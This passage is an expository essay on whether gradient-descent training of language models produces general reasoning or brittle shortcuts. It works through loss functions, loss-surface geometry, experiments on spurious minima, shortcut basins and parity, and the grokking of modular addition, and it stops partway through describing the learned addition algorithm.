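# Does Gradient-Based Training Produce General Reasoning or Only Brittle, Domain-Specific Competence?

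## What next-token training does and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them by gradient descent. A training program measures how badly the network predicted some text, then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it would predict the same text slightly better. Any ability the model has in grammar, arithmetic or logic comes from many of these small adjustments, not from rules that developers wrote into it.

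Researchers disagree about what next-token training produces. A model that adds two numbers correctly may have learned a procedure that works on any two numbers, or habits that work only on sums like those in its training text. General reasoning means applying a method correctly to instances and domains unlike those in training. Competence is brittle if it fails after a change that leaves the problem's logic intact.

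### The loss and one step of gradient descent

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a convenient example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay of June 2026. After the words "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", a good model should give "deserved" or "expected" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The loss turns this into a number. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T and a model with parameters θ, it is

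L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), with the sum running over t from 1 to T.

Each term is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A token at probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61. A step of gradient descent then replaces θ with

θ − η · ∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and η is a small number, the learning rate, that sets the size of the step.

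A toy model has a vocabulary of three words, "deserved", "expected" and "grapes", and its only parameters are one score for each word. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If all three scores start at 0, each word has probability 1/3. The text continues with "deserved", so the loss is log 3, or 1.10. The slope of the loss for each score is the word's probability, minus 1 if the word is the right one, which gives −0.67 for "deserved" and 0.33 for each of the others. With η = 0.5, the scores move to 0.33, −0.17 and −0.17. The probability of "deserved" rises to 0.45, the other two fall to 0.27 each, and the loss falls to 0.79.

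In a real model, training cannot change the scores one at a time like this. Each score depends on many parameters (OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion), and the same parameters produce the scores for every other sentence. A step on the professor's sentence therefore also shifts the model's predictions about sentences it was never trained on. All generalisation, good or bad, comes from this sharing of parameters. Since each step follows only the local slope, training could in principle stall at a poor setting of the parameters, such as a local minimum, where no small change helps.

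### The stages of training

Developers begin with pretraining, which applies this loss to web pages, books, video transcripts and whatever other text they can gather. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss, but on prompts paired with good responses, including worked solutions to problems. The model learns to imitate the responses. Companies also pay people to pick the best of several responses and train the model on those choices, largely to make it helpful and harmless.

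Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces imitation with trial and error. The model writes its own solution to a problem, and an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code, gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the model makes eight attempts and two pass, a common version of the method subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each attempt's reward, so the passing attempts score 0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. Training then raises the probability of every token in the passing attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the failing ones. A mistake halfway through a passing solution therefore gets the same credit as the decisive step. If all eight attempts fail, the scores are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

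This last stage produced what developers call reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another, and a chain of thought as the text a model writes on the way to its answer. Each token in the chain becomes part of the input for the next one, so a longer chain gives the model more computation and a place to keep partial results. Experimenters have to check whether the written steps follow logically and whether the answer depends on them.

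The stages also differ in whether developers have to choose the training material. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed this in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In pretraining, he said, developers don't have to choose because they use all the data they can get. In reinforcement learning, they have to decide which tasks to build, and Sutskever suspects that they take inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the public tests they want a new model to do well on. If so, a high score on such a test is weaker evidence of generality than it looks.

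### Why a low loss does not settle the matter

Suppose someone trains a small network on strings of two and three letters, each paired with an output. The first three rows of this table are training examples, and the last two are not.

| Input | Reverse the string | Swap the first and last letters |
|---|---|---|
| ab | ba | ba |
| cat | tac | tac |
| sun | nus | nus |
| lamp | pmal | paml |
| plane | enalp | elanp |

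On strings of up to three letters, the two rules always give the same output, so a network has the same loss whichever one it follows. Testing on held-out three-letter strings can't show which rule the network follows, because both rules get them all right. These strings are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same process as the training examples. Longer strings are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from the training examples in a stated way, here length. Some of these also fail to distinguish the rules. For example, "book" becomes "koob" under both.

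If the trainer intended the network to learn reversal, swapping the end letters is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution and fails elsewhere. The training data don't show that this rule is wrong. A network could also memorise the answers without learning a rule. The English alphabet allows only 17,576 three-letter strings, and a large enough network can store the output for each one it has seen. Testing on held-out strings of the same length reveals memorisation, but longer strings are needed to detect the swapping rule.

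A further difficulty with ordinary text is that the loss is an average, so two models can have nearly the same loss even if only one of them can do long multiplication. Suppose one token in a million belongs to the answer of a long multiplication. If one model gives those tokens probability 0.01 and a better model gives them 0.99, the first model's loss is 4.6 higher on each of them, which raises its average loss by less than 0.000005.

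Shortcuts of this sort turn up in practice. Mitchell's essay describes a network, reported in a 2018 paper, that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It was more likely to answer "malignant" if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared beside malignant lesions but not benign ones in the training images. In an August 2026 interview, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Mitchell describes an AI system that did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still do the task without the diagrams, apparently because the wording of the questions was correlated with the right answers. Mitchell compares such cases to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reading the questioner's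 face, since it failed if it could not see the questioner or if the questioner did not know the answer.

"Out-of-distribution" is hard to apply to a commercial model because outsiders, unlike the trainer of the string network, don't know exactly which examples it was trained on. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Mitchell takes this as a strong sign that the earlier problems were in the data. In the interview, Mitchell also doubts that transfer has a clear meaning for a system trained on nearly all the mathematics online.

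### Three questions and five kinds of departure

People who argue about whether models "really reason" tend to run together questions that call for different evidence:

- Where does gradient descent end up? This concerns the loss and the shape of its surface, and researchers can study it without asking what the network computes.
- Which rule has the network then learned? To find out, they can look at its internal activity, or build inputs on which the candidate rules give different outputs.
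- How does that rule behave out of distribution? This takes a test set that departs from the training data in a known way.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Gradient descent can reach the lowest possible loss on the strings and still produce a network that swaps letters. A network can also learn something close to the reversal rule and still fail on 400-letter strings because small errors accumulate. Someone who sees only the failure cannot tell which of these happened.

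Departures from the training data come in several kinds, and a model may survive one and not another. For a model that has learned to reverse short words, they would look like this:

- Wording: the request is to write the word backwards instead of to reverse it.
- Size: the word has forty letters.
- Combination: the model must reverse a word and then remove its vowels, having practised each operation only on its own.
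- Domain: the items are musical notes or dates.
- Wholly new task: the model must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples and apply it.

### The positions

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) identifies two predominant views and sides with neither. The first is that language models are "stochastic parrots" that produce statistically likely text, in line with their training objective. The second is that models develop reasoning abilities as their parameters and training data grow.

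In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), who are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, argue that current models already have artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes their definition of general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", where breadth means ability across many domains, depth means strong performance within them, and clear cases such as human beings set what counts as sufficient. In a summary for the University of California, Johnson lists their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal results at olympiads (international competitions for school students) and doctoral-level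 problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had met the lower two. They wrote before May 2026, when a reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, as Quanta Magazine reports.

If they are right, models should handle new wording and larger problems about as well as educated people do, carry skills from one domain to another, and solve many new kinds of puzzle. Their position is hard to refute because people make mistakes too, so a model's failure counts against it only where a capable person would have succeeded. It also rests on behaviour. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that we judge other people's intelligence without looking inside their heads. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied there that a large enough look-up table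 could produce all the right outputs with no intelligence. Salvaggio objects that developers build these systems to produce convincing language, so it is circular to treat convincing language as proof of intelligence. Both objections are strongest against in-distribution tests, because a table that holds only the training examples has no entry for a forty-letter word.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* the same month. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that what Chen and colleagues call intelligence is an increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation of it. Their empirical case is that developers optimise models for benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and that the models then perform worse in real settings that differ only modestly from the tests. They cite medical studies in which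 models stayed accurate with key inputs missing, which suggests a shortcut, and became unstable after minor changes. If they are right, shortcuts should be common even behind perfect test scores, small changes to a problem's wording or size should substantially hurt performance, and this weakness should persist in stronger models.

Their other, conceptual argument is that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. They mention pigeons that learned to sort photographs, including new ones, by whether they had people in them, though nobody credits the birds with abstract reasoning. No score could disprove this argument, and even correct solutions to open problems do not change their minds. Evidence about which rule a network has learned bears on the claim more directly than any benchmark.

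Mitchell's position is different, though it is often counted on the same side. Mitchell holds that models reason differently from people, that their abilities are "jagged" (excellent on one problem, poor on a similar one), and that the usual tests are too badly controlled to show what the models can do. If this is right, we should expect uneven results, with some successes disappearing under the right controls, though we can't tell in advance which ones.

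Sutskever accepts that models generalise, but told Patel that they "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." He compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second will have the better career, and Sutskever says that models resemble the first, only more so. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so efficiently, but it is a poor explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. Sutskever therefore infers that people have a better way of learning altogether.

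Chen and colleagues, quoted by a commenter at Daily Nous, reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is a fair point about skill at chess, but it is less convincing for general reasoning, where the test is how well each would play a game that neither has practised. Sutskever's view predicts that networks will find real rules, but only after far more examples than a person would need. It also predicts that training on mathematics will improve other abilities less than the mathematics scores suggest, and that models will fail at new kinds of puzzle until developers train them on something similar. His view is still compatible with spectacular results in fields where models have trained heavily enough.

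## Local minima, saddle points and flat regions: where gradient descent ends up

Sutskever's view assumes that gradient descent reaches a good solution if it gets enough examples. In large networks, training mostly doesn't get stuck, though for decades many researchers expected it to. The harder problem for general reasoning is which solution training reaches among the many with the same low loss.

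### A loss surface with two parameters

Consider a network with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by a and then by b. Its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1. If the loss is the squared error, it is

f(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

The slopes are 2b(ab − 1) for a and 2a(ab − 1) for b. A critical point is a point where every slope is zero, so a step of gradient descent changes nothing. This loss has critical points at the origin, where both weights are 0 and the loss is 1, and at every point of the curve ab = 1, where the loss is 0.

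The Hessian, the table of second derivatives, distinguishes these. Here its diagonal entries are 2b² and 2a², and the other two are both 4ab − 2. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface along perpendicular directions, positive where the surface bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. The index of a critical point is the fraction of its eigenvalues that are negative. At the origin the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so the index is one half and the origin is a saddle point. A small step from the origin raises the loss if it gives the weights opposite signs and lowers the loss if it gives them the same sign.

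Saddle points slow training down. If training starts at a = b = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.1, each early step multiplies both weights by about 1.2. The loss is still 0.99 after ten steps and 0.75 after twenty, but it is below 0.01 after thirty. Someone who stopped after ten steps would probably mistake the saddle point for a local minimum.

On the curve ab = 1, the eigenvalues are 0 and 2(a² + b²). The zero eigenvalue corresponds to movement along the curve, which leaves the loss unchanged. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although the network multiplies its input by 1 in both cases. Sharpness can therefore differ greatly between weights that compute the same function.

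Sharpness limits the step size. Near a minimum, in a direction with curvature s, the slope at distance u is about s·u, so a step with learning rate η changes the distance to (1 − ηs)u. The distance shrinks only if s is less than 2/η, which is 20 when η = 0.1. At (1, 1), each step multiplies the distance by 0.6 and the weights settle. At (10, 0.1), each step multiplies it by about −19, which moves the weights to the other side of the minimum and about 19 times as far away.

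*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2021) found that in real networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches 2/η. It then stays near that limit while training continues to make progress without diverging. When the learning rate was lowered partway through, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new limit. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behaviour and explains why the final sharpness lands just below 2/η. The learning rate therefore rules out some minima, but it is less clear whether it rules out any functions, since the excluded and permitted minima in the toy example compute the same function.

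### The old fear of bad local minima

Finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bumpy surface is intractable, and a 1992 proof showed that training a very simple network is too. Kawaguchi (2016) writes in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that such worries helped shrink the field, as many researchers turned to models whose loss surface is a single bowl.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that the fear of getting stuck in poor local minima came from picturing surfaces in two or three dimensions. At a typical local minimum, the surface bends upwards in every direction. If each direction independently had an even chance of bending up or down, a critical point with 20 directions would be a local minimum about once in a million times. They drew on a theory of random surfaces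 from statistical physics, in which the odds depend on the loss. The higher the loss at a critical point, the more directions lead down from it. Critical points with high loss are then almost all saddles, and the true local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible.

To see whether this holds for neural networks, they trained small ones on downscaled images and located critical points with Newton's method, which is attracted to saddle points. The index rose with the loss, as the theory predicts. Many eigenvalues were close to zero, so the critical points sit on plateaus. The match was only qualitative, and the networks were tiny, but the results gave researchers a reason to worry less about local minima and more about regions where training slows.

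Kawaguchi then proved part of this for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The toy network above is the smallest example. With squared error and under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle. *Deep linear neural networks with arbitrary loss* (2017) extends the result on local minima to any convex differentiable loss.

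Depth makes saddles harder to escape. Kawaguchi showed that with more than one hidden layer, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at some saddles. The three-weight loss (abc − 1)² has such a saddle at the origin, where every second derivative is zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, weights that all start at 0.01 take roughly 500 steps to reach 0.5, compared with about 22 steps when there are only two weights.

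Practical networks have nonlinear layers. To cover them, Kawaguchi had to make the unrealistic assumption that the input has no influence on which paths through the network are active. Without that assumption, the result can fail. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) had a "student" network learn to copy a "teacher" network. Each neuron in these networks is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which takes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the neurons' outputs. A student with as many neurons as the teacher can copy it perfectly, which makes the loss zero. But for every size from 6 to 20 neurons, Safran and Shamir proved with computer assistance that the loss also has local minima above zero.

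Training got trapped in local minima more often as the number of neurons grew. Of 1,000 runs at each size, 0.3% got trapped with 6 neurons, 34.6% with 10 and 94% with 20. In the 6-neuron example, five student neurons have each nearly matched a teacher neuron, while the sixth points largely away from the remaining teacher neuron. Any small change to the student neurons increases the loss.

Spare neurons made the student much less likely to get trapped. With one spare neuron, only 0.1% of runs got trapped when the teacher had 10 neurons, but 49.1% did when it had 19. With at least two, Safran and Shamir found no traps at any size they tried. Similarly, *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) describes a problem on which small ReLU networks probably get stuck and large ones probably reach the global minimum. These results make it plausible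 that very large networks rarely stall in bad minima, though none of them is a theorem about language models.

Noise also helps training escape local minima. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope at each step from a random sample of the training data, called a batch. The error in the estimate can push the parameters over a barrier. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) examines a small model with a real barrier between a local minimum and the global one. The logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate, so the escape time grew roughly exponentially as the noise shrank. The paper offers this as an explanation of delayed generalisation, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted the training data.

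### Connected minima and the dispute over flatness

The minima of the toy loss form a curve rather than separate pits, and researchers have found something similar in real networks. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov et al., 2018) and *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler et al., 2018) reported that separately trained networks can be joined by curved paths along which the loss stays nearly constant, a property called mode connectivity. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox et al., 2021) later reported low-loss regions of several dimensions that join many trained networks.

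The path usually has to bend. In the toy example, the curve ab = 1 connects (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) at zero loss, but the straight line between them passes through (5.5, 0.55), where the loss is 4.1.

Training can stop at many different points, but it usually stops at one that works on new examples. One long-standing proposal for why is that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so the weights take less information to specify, and according to some theories of learning, simpler descriptions generalise better.

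The best-known evidence for this idea comes from *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016). Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on images and speech, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training data. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the large-batch networks did worse on the test data, by between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points. The large-batch networks also ended up at much sharper minima. For one image network, the measure of sharpness (how much the loss can rise within a small box around the solution) was about 9 with small batches and 925 with large ones. Keskar and colleagues suggest that the noise of small batches pushes the parameters out of sharp minima.

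Too few training steps, rather than batch size itself, may have caused the gap. Large batches mean fewer steps for the same amount of data, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later experiments in which the gap vanished once researchers adjusted the number of steps.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raises the more basic objection. In a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights going into a layer by 10 and divide the weights coming out of it by 10 without changing any output, and so without changing the accuracy on any test. The sharpness can change, though, and with larger factors it can rise without limit. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) in the toy example is the same kind of rescaling. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum does not help, because that volume is infinite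 for every minimum.

This means that raw sharpness can't be what makes a network generalise. It doesn't refute the correlation that Keskar and colleagues measured, since training might never visit the rescaled versions. Even if we knew that the string-reversal network of the previous section sat at a flat minimum, we couldn't tell from that whether it reverses words or swaps their end letters.

### Equal training loss, different behaviour

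Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed that two solutions that fit the training data perfectly can differ widely in test accuracy. They first trained a network on copies of the training images with some pixels blanked out and a random label on every copy, which the network could only memorise. They then continued training on the original images with the correct labels, using plain stochastic gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 56.0% on the test images. The same network trained on the correct labels from an ordinary random start also reached 100% in training, but 84.8% on the test images.

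The bad solutions were close to where the badly started network began. Relative to the size of its weights, that network moved about 0.2 before it fitted the correct labels, while the ordinary one moved about 0.95. Gradient descent had changed the memorising network just enough to classify the training images correctly.

Standard additions to training largely fixed the problem. With random crops and flips of the images and a penalty on large weights, the badly started network reached 94.2%, against 94.7% from an ordinary start. Practitioners wouldn't choose this starting point, so the experiment is little evidence of how often bad solutions arise. It proves that zero training loss doesn't guarantee good generalisation, even in-distribution. It also suggests that good generalisation depends on the starting point and the training recipe, rather than following automatically from gradient descent.

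Ordinary training can also produce different rules from the same data. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, that had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". The fine-tuning runs differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

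The models did similarly well on ordinary test pairs, but they split into two groups on pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One group relied on word overlap. It accepted the second sentence if all its words appeared in the first, so it tended to get the last example wrong. The other group took syntax into account.

These groups were also in different regions of the loss surface. The loss on ordinary test pairs stayed low along the straight line between two models of the same group, but rose to a barrier between models of different groups. Juneja and colleagues call each connected region a basin. A model's basin predicted its behaviour on the special pairs much better than sharpness did.

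The models in the syntactic group had not learned logical implication either. They tended to judge that the second sentence followed from the first whenever it was a complete grammatical unit of the first. Given "If the dog barked, the cat ran", they would wrongly accept "The dog barked". The random seed therefore determined which of two shortcuts a model learned, one more sophisticated than the other.

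Longer training did not reliably fix this. In a related experiment on whether two questions mean the same thing, models near the edge of the word-overlap basin drifted towards the better one, but models deep inside it became more firmly settled there. That is a kind of local minimum that the average loss doesn't reveal. The evidence is limited because BERT is small by current standards, the experiments studied fine-tuning and not pretraining, and the two groups also differed somewhat on ordinary test pairs. Juneja and colleagues also note that most studies of image classification find that separate runs end up in a single basin, after allowing for the arbitrary order of the neurons.

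In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) created a shortcut by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, where the position of the box indicated the correct class. Networks trained on these pictures used the box, while networks trained without boxes used the objects. A curved path of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but a straight one did not. Mode connectivity along a curve therefore does not show that two networks follow the same rule.

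Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a barrier on the straight line between two networks means they use different mechanisms. They have to make an exception for symmetries of the network, such as reordering its neurons, because two points can compute the same function despite a barrier between them, as (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) do.

They also tested whether fine-tuning removes a shortcut. The networks in this table first trained on data in which 60% of the pictures had a box, then on 2,500 pictures without boxes. The figures are accuracies in percent. In the last row, the object no longer matches the label and only the box indicates the label, so a network that doesn't use the box should score about 10.

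| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | Fine-tuning designed to remove the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8 | 74.1 |
| Box in the telltale position | 98.7 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 17.5 | 73.4 |
| Box intact, picture replaced at random | 90.1 | 8.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left the network following the box whenever there was one. Testing only on clean pictures would not reveal this, because the two columns are almost equal there. The special method adds two terms to the loss. One pushes the parameters away from the old solution until a barrier separates them from it, and the other makes the network's internal activity similar for pictures with and without a box. The method worked less well on a version with 100 classes, and it requires knowing what the shortcut is, which developers of language models rarely do. If the result for ordinary fine-tuning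 carries over to language models, supervised fine-tuning on good solutions could improve a model's scores and leave a shortcut from pretraining in place.

### When the gradient contains almost no information

Training can also fail without getting trapped. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, studied the parity problem. The input is a string of d bits, and the correct output is 1 if a hidden subset of the positions contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. A few more than d random examples are usually enough to identify the subset among the 2^d possibilities with simple algebra, and a network of modest width can compute the correct output for any subset. Yet training got worse as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing.

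The reason is that the gradient hardly depends on the secret subset. Write p(x) for the network's output on input x, h(x) for the correct answer and g(x) for the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. With the squared error, the gradient is the average over all inputs of

(p(x) − h(x)) · g(x).

Only the average of h(x)g(x) involves the correct answers, and it measures how well g correlates with the right parity. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated with each other. A single g cannot correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions. The squares of its correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most G², where G² bounds the average squared size of g. Averaged over the possible subsets, the part of the gradient that depends on the answer therefore has a squared size of at most

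G² / 2^d.

For d = 30 the divisor is about a billion. The gradient points in nearly the same direction whichever subset is correct, so following it does not lead to the answer. The bound holds for every architecture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that local minima and saddle points do not seem to cause the failure.

The bound applies only to a subset chosen at random, and networks can learn some fixed parities, such as that of all the bits. It also applies only to the gradient averaged over all inputs. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual random inputs, so the bound does not prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail. The paper also suggests that a carefully chosen starting point might make parities learnable.

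Breaking the problem into parts makes it much easier to learn. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several pictures, each with a line that slopes up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. When they also trained it on the slope of each line, it learned the task within 2,500 steps. Trained only on the final answer, it learned much more slowly, even with 20,000 steps, and with enough pictures it made no progress.

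Something similar probably applies to language models. A text that gives only a problem and its final answer may provide almost no usable signal, while a text that writes out each intermediate result turns the problem into a series of easy predictions. If so, a model may fail at a long calculation because its training text left out the intermediate steps, and adding more bare answers would not help.

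### The landscape of language-model pretraining

Most of these results come from small networks or image classifiers. Recent research on language-model pretraining has favoured another picture, the river valley, which Wen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*. In this picture, steep walls rise on either side of a nearly flat floor that winds through parameter space. *Through the River* (2025) describes it as a hypothesis on which several lines of work have converged. According to *AMUSE* (2026), a few directions have high curvature and many more have little. In experiments it reviews, updates still reduced the training loss when confined to the flat directions, but not when confined to the steep ones.

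*Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) gives the simplest example,

L(x₁, x₂) = γx₁²/2 − x₂,

where x₁ measures the distance from the middle of the valley and x₂ the distance travelled down the river. Each step increases x₂ by the learning rate η, so a high rate makes faster progress. But the noise of the batches keeps knocking x₁ away from zero. With noise of variance σ² in each of d steep directions, this adds roughly dησ²/4 to the loss when η is small. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) calls this a dilemma for the learning rate, since travel favours a large η and a quiet valley favours a small one. Wen and colleagues use it to explain a popular schedule that holds the learning rate high for most of the run and then cuts it. The parameters first travel far down the river and then settle onto its floor, and the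 loss drops quickly at the end.

The example has no minimum, so a pretraining run that resembles it stops partway down the river. According to *FOCUS* (2025), earlier work valued noise for helping training escape local minima and find flatter ones, but in work on language models, noise mainly keeps the parameters off the valley floor. The loss may fall late in training only because the parameters have stopped bouncing between the valley walls, not because the model has learned a new rule.

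The shape of the loss may also be linked to reasoning. In a small model of word pairs, Wen and colleagues proved that predictable tokens correspond to flat directions and uncertain tokens to steep ones. The loss curves less when the model is more certain. With two possible next tokens, one of which has probability p, the loss has curvature p(1 − p) with respect to the difference between their scores. This is 0.25 when the two are equally likely, but only about 0.01 once the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99. The result of a calculation is fully determined by what comes before it, so if the proof carries over to real models, predictions of such tokens would improve slowly along the river, perhaps long after the average loss has nearly levelled off. But the loss could have the same shape whether the river leads to reversing strings or only to swapping their end letters.

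Another line of work tries to repair the notion of flatness with a measure called the local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) defines this coefficient, λ, using the volume V(ε) of parameter settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at the minimum. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d parameters, λ is d/2, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes. Directions that leave the loss unchanged make λ smaller.

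In the toy example, the settings with a loss below ε form a strip along the curve ab = 1 whose width is proportional to √ε. So λ is 1/2, compared with 1 for a bowl with two parameters. The strip is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but it shrinks at the same rate as ε falls, so λ is the same at both points. More generally, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a proof that smooth changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged. The rescaling trick of Dinh and colleagues therefore doesn't affect it.

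The theory also predicts that an idealised Bayesian learner with n training examples and loss L will favour regions where nL + λ log n is small. With a million examples, a λ lower by 100 offsets a loss higher by about 0.0014. Among solutions that fit equally well, the learner favours the simplest, meaning the one with the lowest λ. The simplest solution can be a shortcut rather than the intended rule. Gradient descent is also not a Bayesian learner, so the prediction may not hold for it.

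Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked estimates of λ during the training of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The trend in the estimates changed when recognisable structures formed inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, cautions that this evidence is largely retrospective, because researchers have matched transitions to known events after training but have not yet predicted one. The coefficient can help date a change inside a network, but researchers still have to examine the network's internal activity or test it on new inputs to find out what changed.

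## Modular addition and two-step facts: when small networks move from memorising to a rule

In small networks that learn arithmetic tables, researchers have both worked out the rule from the weights and tested it on every held-out example. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on operations such as division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 wraps round like the hours on a clock, so 96 + 1 gives 0. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol rather than as digits.

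Trained on half of the division table, the network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000, and it took almost a million steps to get nearly all the held-out examples right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation grokking.

The delay is longest when data are scarce. When a network trained on about 25 to 30% of a table of permutations, removing another 1% of the data raised the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Waiting doesn't always help. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised its training data but did not generalise within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table.

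### The rule for addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It fitted these quickly, and after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) it got nearly all the others right too. From its weights and internal activity, they recovered this procedure for adding a and b:

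1. Turn each number into an angle, wa or wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which places the numbers around a circle.
2. Add the angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). The correct answer gets the highest possible score, 1, because its angle differs from that of a + b by a whole number of turns.
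4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total. This network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

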